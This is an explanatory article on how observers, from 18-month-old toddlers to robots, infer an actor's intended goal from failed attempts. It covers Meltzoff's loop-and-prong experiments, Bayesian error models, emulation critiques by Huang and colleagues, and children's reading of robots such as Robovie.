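# Inferring intended goals from failed attempts in infants, animals and robots

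## What a failed attempt can tell an observer

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what that person does. It is easiest when the action succeeds, because the observer can see the result, and harder when the action falls short. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, describes an experiment with 18-month-old children in which an adult sat at a table with a loop of woven nylon and an upright screen with a wooden prong sticking out of it. The adult lifted the loop toward the prong but let go slightly too far to the left, and the loop dropped to the table. On the second try the adult let go too far to the right, and on the third too low, so that the loop landed directly under the prong. The adult never said that anything had gone wrong or pulled a face.

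If the adult now passes the loop and the prong to someone who has been watching, that observer could copy the movement and drop the loop beside the prong. An observer who took the drops for mistakes could do anything with the loop except drop it there. Or the observer could hang the loop on the prong, which nobody in the room has done yet.

Developmental psychologists care about the choice because the way a child handles the loop can show whether they saw a movement or an attempt, even if they are too young to answer questions. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) calls understanding intentions the foundational skill in reading other minds. Robot builders have a practical reason to care. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most collections of robot training data are heavily skewed toward expert successes, and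 their makers often throw failed attempts away or label them only coarsely.

### Goals, attempts and errors

A goal is the state of the world an actor means to bring about, such as a loop hanging on a prong. Psychologists also use the word for the actor's mental picture of that state. Tomasello and colleagues use "goal" only for the mental picture and call the state itself the desired result. They define an intention as a goal plus the plan the actor has chosen for reaching it.

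A failed attempt is an action that doesn't achieve the result the actor was aiming for, so you can't tell from the movement alone whether an attempt failed. If the adult wanted the loop on the table, all three drops were successes. Tomasello and colleagues similarly point out that the same arm motion can hand something over as a gift, a loan or a sale, or to get rid of it. They add that people who fail typically keep trying, and often vary how they try, so a series of slightly different drops is roughly what one would expect from someone with an unmet goal.

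An observer, who may be a child or a robot, learns from the actions of a demonstrator. When the demonstrator fails, the observer can treat the failure as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted and pursue that result (the goal reading), or treat it as an example of what not to do (the avoidance reading). With the loop, an observer who takes the goal reading tries to put it on the prong. The avoidance reading rules out only three places on the table, so the observer could still do anything else with the loop, such as wearing it.

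The avoidance reading looks weak here, but it suits some settings well. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a recording of a robot hitting an obstacle shows which situations are dangerous but contains no action worth imitating. Their robot learns its actions only from successful runs, while collisions lower its estimates of how promising the situations around them are. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) compares failure to a dead end in a maze, which nobody should walk down twice. Its training rule scores a robot's run at 1 if the task succeeds and at −1 otherwise, which moves the robot's later movements toward the successes and away from the failures.

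In both of those systems, somebody has already defined success. The navigating robot has the position of its target and a penalty for crashing. The observer of the loop has no such definition. To class the drops as failures, that observer needs some idea of what the adult wanted, and forming that idea is already most of the inference that the goal reading describes. So the avoidance reading fits cases where the goal is known but reaching it is difficult, while the goal reading fits cases where the goal is unknown. An observer can also combine the two. Idrees and Choi (2026), in *Track-and-Complete*, note that robot learning has traditionally used failures only as negative examples, although a failure can also reveal the outcome that the person intended.

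An error model is an observer's set of assumptions about how, and how often, an actor falls short of a goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistaken goals, mistaken plans and mistaken actions. Someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks has a mistaken goal if they have the wrong spelling in mind and stack "paer". Someone in a maze of locked doors has a mistaken plan if they use a key too early and can't open the next door. Dropping a block in the wrong place is a mistaken action, which is the kind of error the adult with the loop appears to make.

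### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's confidence in a hypothesis. The observer starts with the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The observer then does the same for every rival hypothesis. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives each hypothesis's posterior, its probability given the evidence.

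For a goal G and evidence E, with P(E | G) standing for "the probability of E given G", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has a version equivalent to this:

P(G | E) = P(G) × P(E | G) / [P(G) × P(E | G) + P(not G) × P(E | not G)]

The rule is shorter in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | G) / P(E | not G). Evidence therefore supports a goal exactly when it is more probable with that goal than without it. A clumsy drop can be unlikely and still be strong evidence for a goal, if it would be far less likely from a person who wanted something else.

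### The loop and the prong in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The observer considers only two goals, "loop on prong" and "loop on table". People who let go of things above a table usually mean to put them down, so the observer gives "loop on table" a prior of 0.7 and "loop on prong" 0.3.

The observer sees the loop land on the table right beside the prong. An adult who wants the loop on the prong will sometimes succeed and sometimes miss by a little, and the observer puts the probability of such a near miss at 0.2. An adult who only wants the loop on the table can drop it anywhere on the table, and the area beside the prong is a small part of that, so the probability of a drop there is 0.02.

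After one near miss, the product for "loop on prong" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the product for "loop on table" is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. The posterior for "loop on prong" is 0.06 / 0.074, or about 0.81. A single drop has turned the less likely goal into the favourite. A second near miss raises the figure to about 0.98. For all three:

- loop on prong: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0024
- loop on table: 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0000056
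- posterior for loop on prong: 0.0024 / 0.0024056 ≈ 0.998

The observer starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the prong is the goal. Each miss multiplies those odds by ten, so three misses raise them to about 429 to 1.

Multiplying the likelihoods like this assumes that the misses are independent given the goal, so that one miss makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real misses often share a cause. An adult who misjudges the distance to the prong may do so every time. If the first miss made the other two certain whatever the goal, three drops would be no more informative than one, and the posterior would stay at 0.81. The drops' different locations also matter, because three drops on one spot would suggest that the adult wanted the loop there. Meltzoff varied the misses by design, and they do not approach the prong step by step, so an observer cannot identify the prong as the goal just by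 extending the series.

The figure of 0.998 also depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the observer adds a third possibility, that the adult is playing a game of dropping the loop as close to the prong as possible without hooking it. The game has a prior of 0.01, subtracted from the prior of "loop on table", and a player manages a near miss nine times in ten. After three near misses, the game has a probability of about 0.75, and "loop on prong" falls to about 0.25. Bayes' rule ranks only the goals the observer has thought of, and Alanqary and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of where those goals come from in their model.

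### An observer who rules out error

An observer choosing between the two original goals might instead assume that people always achieve what they set out to do. Under that assumption, an adult who wanted the loop on the prong would have put it there, so the likelihood of a near miss given that goal is 0. The product for "loop on prong" becomes 0.3 × 0 = 0, and the posterior is 0 after the first drop. No later evidence can raise it, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. "Loop on table" gets probability 1, and the observer concludes that the adult meant to put the loop on the table and succeeded all three times.

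Both observers saw the same drops and began with the same priors, so they differ only in their error models. An observer has to allow for error to treat a failure as evidence of a goal.

The amount of error also matters. The table below repeats the example, varying only the probability of a near miss for an adult who wants the loop on the prong.

| Probability of a near miss if the goal is "loop on prong" | Probability of "loop on prong" after three near misses |
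|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 |

At 0.02 a near miss is equally likely under both goals, so the observer learns nothing from it. That row applies if the observer thinks the adult is so skilful that near misses are rare, or so unskilled that the loop lands beside the prong no more often than if it were dropped at random on the table. Near misses suggest a failed attempt when the actor is skilled enough to come close but not so skilled that misses are rare. Below 0.02, a near miss makes it more likely that the adult meant to drop the loop beside the prong, because someone that skilful would rarely do so by accident.

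Spelling correction relies on the same calculation. A typing error is a failed attempt at a word, and a spelling corrector has to infer the intended word. The textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* by Jurafsky and Martin (2026) uses the term "error model" for the probability of typing one string when the writer intended another. One of its examples is the phrase "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, so the writer may have meant it. With an assumed rate of one wrong word in twenty, "the" is about 35 times as probable as "thew". If that slip were forty times rarer, "thew" would be slightly more probable. Jurafsky and Martin also note that where errors are rare enough, the program may leave the word as typed.

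Some working software has also used assumptions close to the error-free one. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe earlier goal-recognition programs that calculated likelihoods on the assumption that an actor can always still reach the goal. When an actor made an irreversible mistake, such as using the only key on the wrong door, those programs could not infer what the actor had wanted.

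An observer has to choose an error model, because one cannot be learned from behaviour alone, however long the observer watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores states or actions by how desirable they are, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. The observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

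The three drops therefore fit a clumsy adult who wants the loop on the prong, or a precise adult who wants it in three particular places on the table. They also fit an adult who wants the loop kept off the prong, consistently acts against that wish by trying to put it on, and fails. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person has a counterpart of about equal complexity with the opposite reward function, and that some absurd accounts are simpler than the reasonable one. The observer has to make assumptions about wants or errors that observation cannot supply. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

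## Toddlers complete acts they saw an adult fail to finish

Before 1995, most experiments on how children understand other minds relied on talking to them, which made it hard to test anyone younger than about two. Meltzoff wanted a test for toddlers who could not yet explain what they thought, so he used their habit of copying adults. In his test, an adult tries and fails to do something with an object, and then the child gets the object. The experimenter looks for the target act, which is the action the adult was apparently trying to complete.

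### Five objects and four groups

The loop and prong belonged to a set of five objects that Meltzoff's laboratory made specially, so that no child could have played with them before. The other four were:

- a dumbbell of two wooden cubes and tightly fitting tubes, which came apart with a hard pull
- a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer, and a stick for pressing it
- a cylinder, and a loop of beads that fitted inside it
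- a plastic square with a hole in the middle, and a short upright dowel that fitted through the hole

Forty children took part, all within a week of turning 18 months. Each sat on a parent's lap across the table from the experimenter, who demonstrated something with an object three times in about 20 seconds and then put it in front of the child. The child had 20 seconds from first touching the object to play with it before the next one came out. The experimenter could say things like "it's your turn" but never described the actions. As with the loop, he gave no sign of having failed, such as saying "Whoops!"

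Meltzoff randomly assigned ten children to each of four groups. One group saw the experimenter perform all five target acts, and another saw him fail at all five. In the failed attempts with the dumbbell, he gripped the two cubes and pulled, but one hand slipped off the end and the dumbbell stayed in one piece. He alternated the direction of the slip on each try. With the box, he aimed the stick at the button but hit the surface to the left of it, then to the right, then too high, so the buzzer never sounded. The beads fell outside the cylinder every time, once after their tip had crossed the rim.

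The other two groups were controls. Children in the baseline group got the objects without any demonstration. If the look of a dumbbell were enough to make a toddler pull it apart, these children would have pulled it apart too.

In the neutral-handling group, the experimenter handled each object for as long as in the demonstrations but didn't perform the target act or seem to be trying to. This group tested whether toddlers simply do more with things an adult has just touched. The experimenter pushed the dumbbell's cubes inward and slid the stick across the box, right over the button. He also dropped the loop directly below the prong, where it had landed in the third failed attempt, but this time he didn't seem to be trying to hang it up.

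### How the toddlers responded

Meltzoff edited the videotapes to show only the children's own play, and a coder who did not know which group each child was in then scored the tapes. The table shows how many of the ten children in each group performed each target act.

| Object | Target act | No demonstration | Neutral handling | Failed attempts | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | pull it apart | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
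| Box | press the button with the stick | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Loop and prong | hang the loop on the prong | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Cylinder and beads | lower the beads inside | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Square and dowel | fit the square over the dowel | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean target acts per child, out of 5 | | 1.20 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.80 |

The children who had seen only failed attempts performed about as many target acts as those who had seen completed ones, with no significant difference between the two groups. Both groups performed significantly more target acts than either control group. Every child in the failed-attempt group performed at least two, while no child in either control group performed more than three. The square was the hardest object, but six of the ten children who had seen the experimenter fit it over the dowel couldn't do it either, which Meltzoff attributed to poor dexterity.

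The toddlers were also quick. Those who had seen failed attempts performed the target act an average of 5.10 seconds after first touching the object (Meltzoff's discussion gives 5.01), compared with 3.97 seconds for those who had seen full demonstrations. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten children per group and times that varied a lot, the experiment could easily have missed a real delay of a second. Meltzoff searched the tapes for children using trial and error and found none. The toddlers who saw failed attempts also didn't need practice at working out what the adult meant to do, since eight of the ten performed the target act with the first object, compared with five of the twenty in the control groups.

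Neither an avoidance reading, which rules out only the misses, nor simple copying would predict these results, although children of this age copy readily. Nine of the ten children in the neutral-handling group reproduced at least one of the experimenter's pointless movements, such as pushing the dumbbell's cubes inward, while only two of the other thirty children made any of those movements. A goal reading can accommodate this, because when an adult pushes on a dumbbell and seems to be doing nothing else, pushing it may be the best guess at what the adult wants to do.

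Meltzoff thought it unlikely that the toddlers were trying to copy the misses and hit the target by accident, partly because missing was easier than succeeding. Letting the square slide off the dowel, for example, takes less skill than fitting it on. He also noticed that when children's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, as the adult's had, they immediately pulled harder and stopped when it came apart. If they had been trying to copy the slip, they would have been finished as soon as their hands came off.

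A child who watches an adult tug at a dumbbell may learn how the toy works without thinking about what the adult wants. The two control groups do not rule out this explanation, which later experimenters investigated.

### A machine with slipping pincers

In his second experiment, Meltzoff tested whether the movements alone could suggest the target act. He built a small box with two upright mechanical arms, each ending in a pair of pincers. A hidden experimenter worked the arms from behind. The pincers held the dumbbell by its cubes. One arm moved outward until its pincers slid off the end, and a light spring closed them as they came free, much like fingers losing their grip.

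In a new group of sixty 18-month-olds, thirty watched a woman try and fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and the other thirty watched the machine make the same motions. Both groups watched the demonstration more than 98% of the time. None of the children fussed or turned to a parent, so the machine does not seem to have bored or frightened them. Afterward, 60% of the children who had watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine.

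This is good evidence that the movement alone did not suggest the target act. It is weaker evidence about goals, because no group saw the machine succeed. If toddlers learn little from any machine, they would do badly after a machine's failure whether or not they thought the machine had a goal.

In an experiment by Slaughter and Corbett (2007), infants of 12 and 18 months performed more target acts after watching human hands produce a result than after watching mechanical pincers or hands in mittens produce it, according to *The Importance of Imitation for Theories of Social-Cognitive Development* (Meltzoff and Williamson, 2010). The mittens had human hands inside them, so an unfamiliar appearance may be enough to put infants off.

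### Goals or intentions?

Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not things, in terms of goals and intentions. He was more cautious about exactly what the toddlers understood, and considered that they might have been extending a physical pattern, seeing that the adult's actions had a goal, or attributing an intention to the adult's mind.

Meltzoff ruled out the purely physical explanation, that toddlers were just extending a pattern of movement. Infants can extend patterns, as when they look ahead to where a moving object will reappear. But the adult's varied misses didn't lead up to the target act, and toddlers who were extending a pattern should also have completed the act after watching the machine make the same movements.

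Meltzoff left open whether the toddlers understood only the goal of an act or also the intention behind it. A child can understand that pulling on a dumbbell is for getting it apart without supposing that something in the adult's mind is causing the pulling. Meltzoff used the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two kinds of intention. A prior intention is a plan formed before acting, which may never be carried out. An intention in action is the purpose that makes a movement deliberate as it happens, rather than a reflex or an accident. Meltzoff doubted that 18-month-olds think about prior intentions. He considered it possible that they understand intentions in action, but his results would look the same if they understood only goals.

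### Younger infants

Meltzoff suggested that infants come to understand intentions first in simple body movements, then in actions on objects, and then in the use of one object as a tool to act on another. Infants start to consider people in relation to objects at around 9 to 12 months, and their understanding of tools changes sharply at around 15 to 18 months. If he is right, a one-year-old might understand that someone is reaching for a toy, but not that someone who misses a button with a stick is trying to press it.

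Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, repeated Meltzoff's test with 12- and 18-month-olds. The 18-month-olds again completed the adult's unsuccessful actions, but the 12-month-olds seldom did. Itakura (2008), in *Development of Mentalizing and Communication*, reports that other researchers have obtained Meltzoff's result at 15 months. Toddlers therefore seem to start completing other people's failed acts between 12 and 15 months.

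Bellagamba and Tomasello also showed some infants only the result of an action. Infants of both ages reproduced the action less often after this than after seeing the action and its result together. So infants learn from watching the person act as well as from seeing the result, and a failed attempt still shows them the action.

The 12-month-olds may have done badly because they did not recognise the failed attempts as attempts, or because they understood them but could not plan and carry out the target act themselves. Experiments that measure only where and how long infants look can help to separate these explanations, because infants don't have to do anything with an object. In a habituation experiment, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until they lose interest, and then sees a changed version. If infants look longer when the actor's goal changes than when only the actor's movement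 changes, the experimenters infer that the infants were keeping track of the goal.

Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, used this method to compare successful and failed reaches. Infants of 10 and 12 months recognised that both kinds of reach had a goal, but eight-month-olds recognised this only when the reach succeeded. Hamlin, Newman and Wynn (2009) concluded that infants can infer unfulfilled goals at eight months, so the lower age limit is in dispute.

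At 12 months, infants can recognize the goal of a failed reach but rarely complete a failed act. This is probably due in part to the different responses the tasks require. The goal of a reach may also be easier to infer because the infant can already see the object, whereas an infant watching beads fall beside a cylinder has to work out an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.

Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, measured looking and copying in the same children. They tested 104 German 12-month-olds with a toy pig wearing a hat. An experimenter took the hat off and put it back on four times while an eye tracker recorded whether each infant looked at the pig's head before the hat got there. Fifteen minutes later, the infants had a chance to copy the action. Those who had anticipated where the hat was going were more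 likely to copy it, although differences in general cognitive development explained part of the link. The experimenter always succeeded, so the study did not test how infants respond to failed attempts.

In a well-known related study from 2007, Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character who tried and failed to climb a hill. They reported that the infants preferred a second character who helped the climber to one who got in the way. Attempts to repeat this had mixed results. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a project of the ManyBabies consortium of developmental psychologists, recently tested the preference with a standard procedure in 37 laboratories on five continents, with a final sample of 567 babies. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* reports that the babies showed no evidence of the preference.

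A baby who prefers the helper for the right reason must understand that the climber wants to reach the top. But a baby could understand this and still not care who helps, so the missing preference doesn't show whether the babies understood the climber. The result is mainly a reason to be cautious about findings from a few dozen infants. Meltzoff's procedure does not seem to have been tested on a comparable scale, but the gap he found was very large (40 target acts in 50 chances after failed attempts, against 12 in 50 at baseline), and Bellagamba and Tomasello found the same behaviour at 18 months in a separate sample.

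### Puppets, robots and people on screens

Toddlers can infer goals from the failed attempts of some non-human actors, although they did not do so with Meltzoff's machine. Itakura describes an experiment by Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn (2001) in which the actor was an object resembling an orangutan, with eyes and a nose but no mouth. It appeared to move by itself and responded to the infants' actions. Fifteen-month-olds completed the acts that it failed to finish. They also directed more communicative behaviour at it than at a similar object that had no face and did not move.

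Unlike Meltzoff's machine, the orangutan had eyes and behaved socially. Itakura and his colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two traits with Robovie, a humanoid robot with eyes and mechanical arms. Children aged 24 to 35 months watched videos of Robovie with a dumbbell, a cup and some beads, and a peg with an elastic band. Some saw it succeed and others saw it fail. In two of the four demonstration conditions, Robovie made eye contact with an adult in the video before and after the action. In the other two, the adult behaved the same way but Robovie did not meet his eyes. A fifth group simply got the objects to play with.

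The children copied Robovie's successful acts whether or not it had made eye contact, but they completed its failed acts only if it had. The successful demonstrations fill the gap in Meltzoff's second experiment by showing that the children could learn from this robot. They also make it harder to argue that eye contact merely made the video more engaging, since that should have increased copying of the successful acts too. The children seem to have needed some sign of social behaviour from the robot before they would infer what it was trying to do.

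In Ritsumeikan University's *Understanding Human Nature through Interactions between Children and Robots*, Itakura suggests more broadly that toddlers judge how human a robot is by social signals such as eye contact, and that robots built to work with people may not need a humanoid form. The experiment showed that a humanoid body was not enough without eye contact. It did not test whether eye contact would be enough without a humanoid body, because every demonstration used the same humanoid robot, although the orangutan's success suggests it might be.

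Another complication is that the children watched Robovie on a screen. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* (Bellagamba and colleagues, 2012), 18- and 24-month-olds watched a video of an adult's failed attempts and seldom completed the acts. Toddlers generally copy less from video than from a live person. Meltzoff and Williamson suggest two causes. One is that children have difficulty applying something seen on a flat screen to a solid object. In one experiment, 15-month-olds copied a button press better from one real toy to another, or from one screen to another, than between a screen and a real toy. The other is that a person on video usually doesn't respond to the child. Two-year-olds copied more from an adult on closed-circuit television who could see and react to them.

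Bellagamba and colleagues' results fit the idea that company matters, since the children who did better also tended to share more attention with the experimenter watching the video with them. In Itakura's experiment, the children in both conditions watched a video, so the screen does not explain the effect of Robovie's eye contact. But the screen makes it hard to compare the robot with a human demonstrator, and the experiment had no group that watched a person fail on the same screen.

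Few studies have examined how children interpret a robot's failures. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a 2024 review of work with infants and toddlers, lists ten studies of how young children understand the actions of humanoid robots, only one of which concerns failed actions. The other nine show that children interpret some parts of a robot's behaviour more easily than others. Manzi and colleagues (2022), in *Infants' Prediction of Humanoid Robot's Goal-Directed Action*, found that thirty 17-month-olds anticipated the target of a reach whether a person or a humanoid robot was reaching. Infants have more trouble with a robot's gaze. They follow it, but the review describes signs that they don't always think the robot is looking at something for a reason. They do better if the robot speaks to them about the object or has already interacted socially with an adult.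 Itakura found something similar for failed attempts.

More recent work suggests that children infer little from a robot's gaze alone. Manzi and colleagues (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, tested whether children infer what someone likes from where they look. According to ScienceBlog's *Young Children Can Read Human Eyes for Hidden Desires*, 58 children in Milan, aged three to five, watched short videos of either a person or the robot Robovie. They inferred preferences from the person's gaze but not from the robot's.

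The different tasks may explain why this result doesn't match Itakura's, even though these children were older and saw the same kind of robot. The children in Milan had to infer a preference from gaze. Itakura's children also saw the robot pull at a dumbbell or drop beads beside a cup, so they could have inferred the goal from the action itself, and the eye contact may only have led them to think that the robot had one.

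## Whether the objects alone could explain the toddlers' success

A toddler who watches a string of beads fall beside a cylinder sees an adult who seems to be trying to do something, but also sees an open container that would hold the beads and the beads moving toward its opening. The objects and their movement might be enough to suggest putting the beads inside, whatever the adult wanted. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, tested whether toddlers could have passed Meltzoff's test in this way.

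### Learning from objects

Emulation means reproducing a result, or an object's movement, without copying the actions of the person who produced it. A child who finds the beads in the cylinder and later puts them there in their own way is emulating. The term covers several processes. In affordance learning, the child watches the objects and discovers an affordance, which is something an object makes possible, such as holding beads. In object movement reenactment, the child makes the object follow the path it took before. Emulation can also involve inferring a goal. In goal emulation, the child understands that the person wanted the result but achieves it in a different way.

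Stimulus enhancement is a simpler explanation. The adult's handling draws the child's attention to an object or part of it, and the child then acts there. A child who is holding beads and looking at the rim of a cylinder may well drop them in.

Meltzoff included the neutral-handling group to address this possibility, but Huang and colleagues argue that it did so only partly. In neutral handling, the beads fell to the table without touching the cylinder. In the failed attempts, as Huang and colleagues staged them, the tip of the beads always crossed the rim before the experimenter let go. Similarly, the experimenter slid the square upright along the edge of the base in neutral handling, but in the failed attempts he brought it down over the base almost flat, much as he would to fit it onto the dowel. A near miss resembles the target act, so it shows much of what the target act would show about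 the objects. Charman (2002) argues that neutral handling might draw a child's attention to the objects but gives a weaker clue to how they fit together.

### Hiding the adult's hands

For their first experiment, Huang and colleagues recruited forty 19-month-olds from London playgroups and made copies of Meltzoff's five objects. They assigned ten children to each of four groups. Three groups repeated Meltzoff's conditions, with one watching the full demonstration, one the failed attempts and one the neutral handling.

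The fourth group, the emulation group, saw only how the objects looked before and after the target act. The experimenter left the beads and cylinder on the table for 10 seconds, then put a cardboard screen in front of them and lowered the beads into the cylinder behind it. He took the screen away and left the result in view for another 10 seconds, with the cylinder tilted so that the child could see inside. He then put everything back behind the screen and gave the objects to the child. For the box, he kept the screen up, and the children only heard the buzzer.

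Children had 20 seconds with each object, as in Meltzoff's experiment. Huang and colleagues also scored each child's first action separately, reasoning that a child who has learned an act by watching should perform it straight away, whereas a child who is exploring might come across it later. The table shows the average proportion of the five target acts that children in each group performed.

| What the children saw | Within 20 seconds | As the first action |
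|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | .76 | .60 |
| Failed attempts | .54 | .32 |
| Start and end states only (emulation) | .48 | .26 |
| Neutral handling | .25 | .12 |

Within 20 seconds, the full-demonstration and failed-attempt groups both performed significantly more target acts than the neutral-handling group. The emulation group did not differ significantly from either the failed-attempt group or the neutral-handling group. On first actions, the full-demonstration group did significantly better than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

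With ten children per group, an experiment can detect a large difference, such as the one between .76 and .25, but it cannot show that two groups are equal. Estimated from the spread of the scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the failed-attempt and emulation groups runs from about −.19 to .31. At the top of that range, children who watched failures would produce one and a half more target acts out of five than children who saw results, which is slightly more than the advantage the failed-attempt group had over neutral handling. If the true difference is .06, as observed, an experiment would need roughly 300 children per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

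Even if the scores were equal, the children might have reached them in different ways. The emulation group saw the loop hanging on the prong and could reproduce that result, whereas the failed-attempt group never saw it there. In the emulation group, 34% of first touches were on a part the experimenter had not handled, compared with 6% in the failed-attempt group. This is unsurprising, since the emulation group had not seen where he put his hands. A few children in the emulation group began by pressing the button on the box with a finger, which no child did after watching the experimenter use the stick, successfully or not.

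Huang and colleagues put most weight on the toddlers' first actions. They ask why toddlers who had worked out what the adult wanted would usually do something else first. This is a reasonable challenge, but a child who knows what an adult was trying to do with a new toy may still want to play with it first. When children in the failed-attempt group did perform a target act, they took 5.91 seconds on average, close to the 5.41 seconds in the full-demonstration group and much less than the 10.91 seconds after neutral handling. Children in the failed-attempt group also had weaker evidence of the goal than children who had seen the finished act. A child who thinks the beads probably belong in the cylinder has more reason to explore than one who has seen them go in, so a difference in certainty could also explain why the toddlers usually did something else first.

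### Holding the parts close together

In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested forty 17-month-olds. They kept the full-demonstration, failed-attempt and emulation groups and replaced the neutral-handling group with one they called spatial contiguity. The experimenter held the beads still about a centimetre above the cylinder for 10 seconds, then put them back. He did the same with the loop in front of the prong, the stick above the button and the square above its base. The dumbbell starts in one piece, so he held it by its two cubes. He showed each arrangement only once, because children might have taken a series of them for repeated failures.

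| What the children saw | Within 20 seconds | As the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | .70 | .62 |
| Failed attempts | .44 | .24 |
| Parts held close together (spatial contiguity) | .48 | .28 |
| Start and end states only (emulation) | .39 | .16 |

The differences within 20 seconds were not quite statistically significant (p = .064). On first actions, the full-demonstration group again did significantly better than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Huang and colleagues concluded that drawing attention to the right parts of the objects could prompt the target acts as often as failed attempts did.

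That conclusion requires a neutral-handling or baseline group, which the experiment lacked. Without one, the experiment cannot show that the children in the three lower-scoring groups learned anything from what they saw. The neutral-handling score of .25 in the first experiment suggests that they did, but it came from different children who were about two months older.

Holding the beads over the cylinder may also have suggested a goal, since the adult looks about to lower them in. Showing the pose once makes it look less like a failure, but it can still look like the start of an action. Huang and colleagues raise the separate possibility that the movement toward the cylinder taught children how the objects fit together. In that case, the group's success would be partly due to emulation, and the experiment would not isolate stimulus enhancement.

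### Failed attempts with nobody there

The emulation group's success leaves a gap in the argument, because those children saw the finished result. Huang and Charman (2005) addressed this gap with edited videos in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants’ imitation of actions on objects*. They showed 17-month-olds in Taiwan films of the five objects that never showed the demonstrator's face. One version erased the demonstrator while the objects were moving, so that the stick seemed to rise from the table, travel to the box and press the button by itself. The other erased the moving object and left a pair of hands gesturing at nothing. Both versions began and ended with the same still images as the unedited film.

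Within 20 seconds, children who had watched the objects move by themselves performed 64% of the target acts, about the same as children who had watched the unedited film (60%). Children who had watched only the hands performed 30%, which was not significantly more than the 16% performed by children who had seen no action.

The poor result for hands alone fits other evidence that toddlers copy outcomes before they copy movements. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors* (Jones, 2012), adults bent an arm and knocked a plastic cup with the elbow in front of 160 children aged 14 to 31 months. Almost no child under two copied either movement, and the younger children mostly just hit the cup.

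Huang and Charman then applied the same editing to failed attempts. In this film, the stick rose, moved toward the box and came down beside the button, with nobody holding it and no buzzer sounding. Ten children who saw these misses performed 56% of the target acts, and ten others who saw the objects complete the acts by themselves performed 60%. Both groups did significantly better than the children in the previous experiment who had seen no action. This is the best evidence for an explanation based on objects, because the children who saw the misses had neither a finished result to reproduce nor a person visibly trying to produce one. However, each clip opened with a still image of the demonstrator's hands resting beside the object, so the person was not completely absent.

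### The problem of the dumbbell

Meltzoff's experiment with a machine seems to contradict the idea that an object's movements are enough. If they were, about as many toddlers should have pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the machine's pincers slip as after watching a woman's hands slip, but far fewer did so after watching the pincers.

However, the dumbbell was also the exception in Huang and Charman's experiment. Ten children watched a film in which the dumbbell moved by itself but failed to come apart. None of them pulled it apart as their first action, and four did so within 20 seconds, compared with two of the ten who had seen no action. Huang and Charman point out that the dumbbell in their film floated in one piece, so nothing showed that it had separable parts. The other objects move toward the places where they fit even when they miss, but a failed attempt to pull the dumbbell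 apart leaves it looking the same.

Meltzoff tried the machine only with the dumbbell, the object that offers an emulating child the fewest clues, so we can't tell from his result what toddlers would do if a machine dropped beads beside a cylinder. The dumbbell is also the hardest case for an explanation based only on objects. Eight of the ten toddlers who saw Meltzoff's experimenter fail with it pulled it apart, although they had seen no sign that it would separate. They must have learned something from the man's hands, perhaps his goal, or perhaps just where to grip and which way to pull, which the machine's pincers might show less clearly.

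Meltzoff does not seem to have answered these criticisms point by point. His 2010 review with Williamson mentions Huang and Charman once, in a list of work on how infants combine imitation with their own knowledge of physical outcomes. The review still relies on the machine experiment. It also reports a 2007 experiment in which Meltzoff found that infants were more likely to reproduce an event if they thought a person had caused it than if it seemed to happen by itself. However, Huang and Charman cite a 2004 experiment by Thompson and Russell in which infants who saw a cloth move with nobody touching it and carry a toy within reach were then as successful at getting the toy as those who had watched a person do it.

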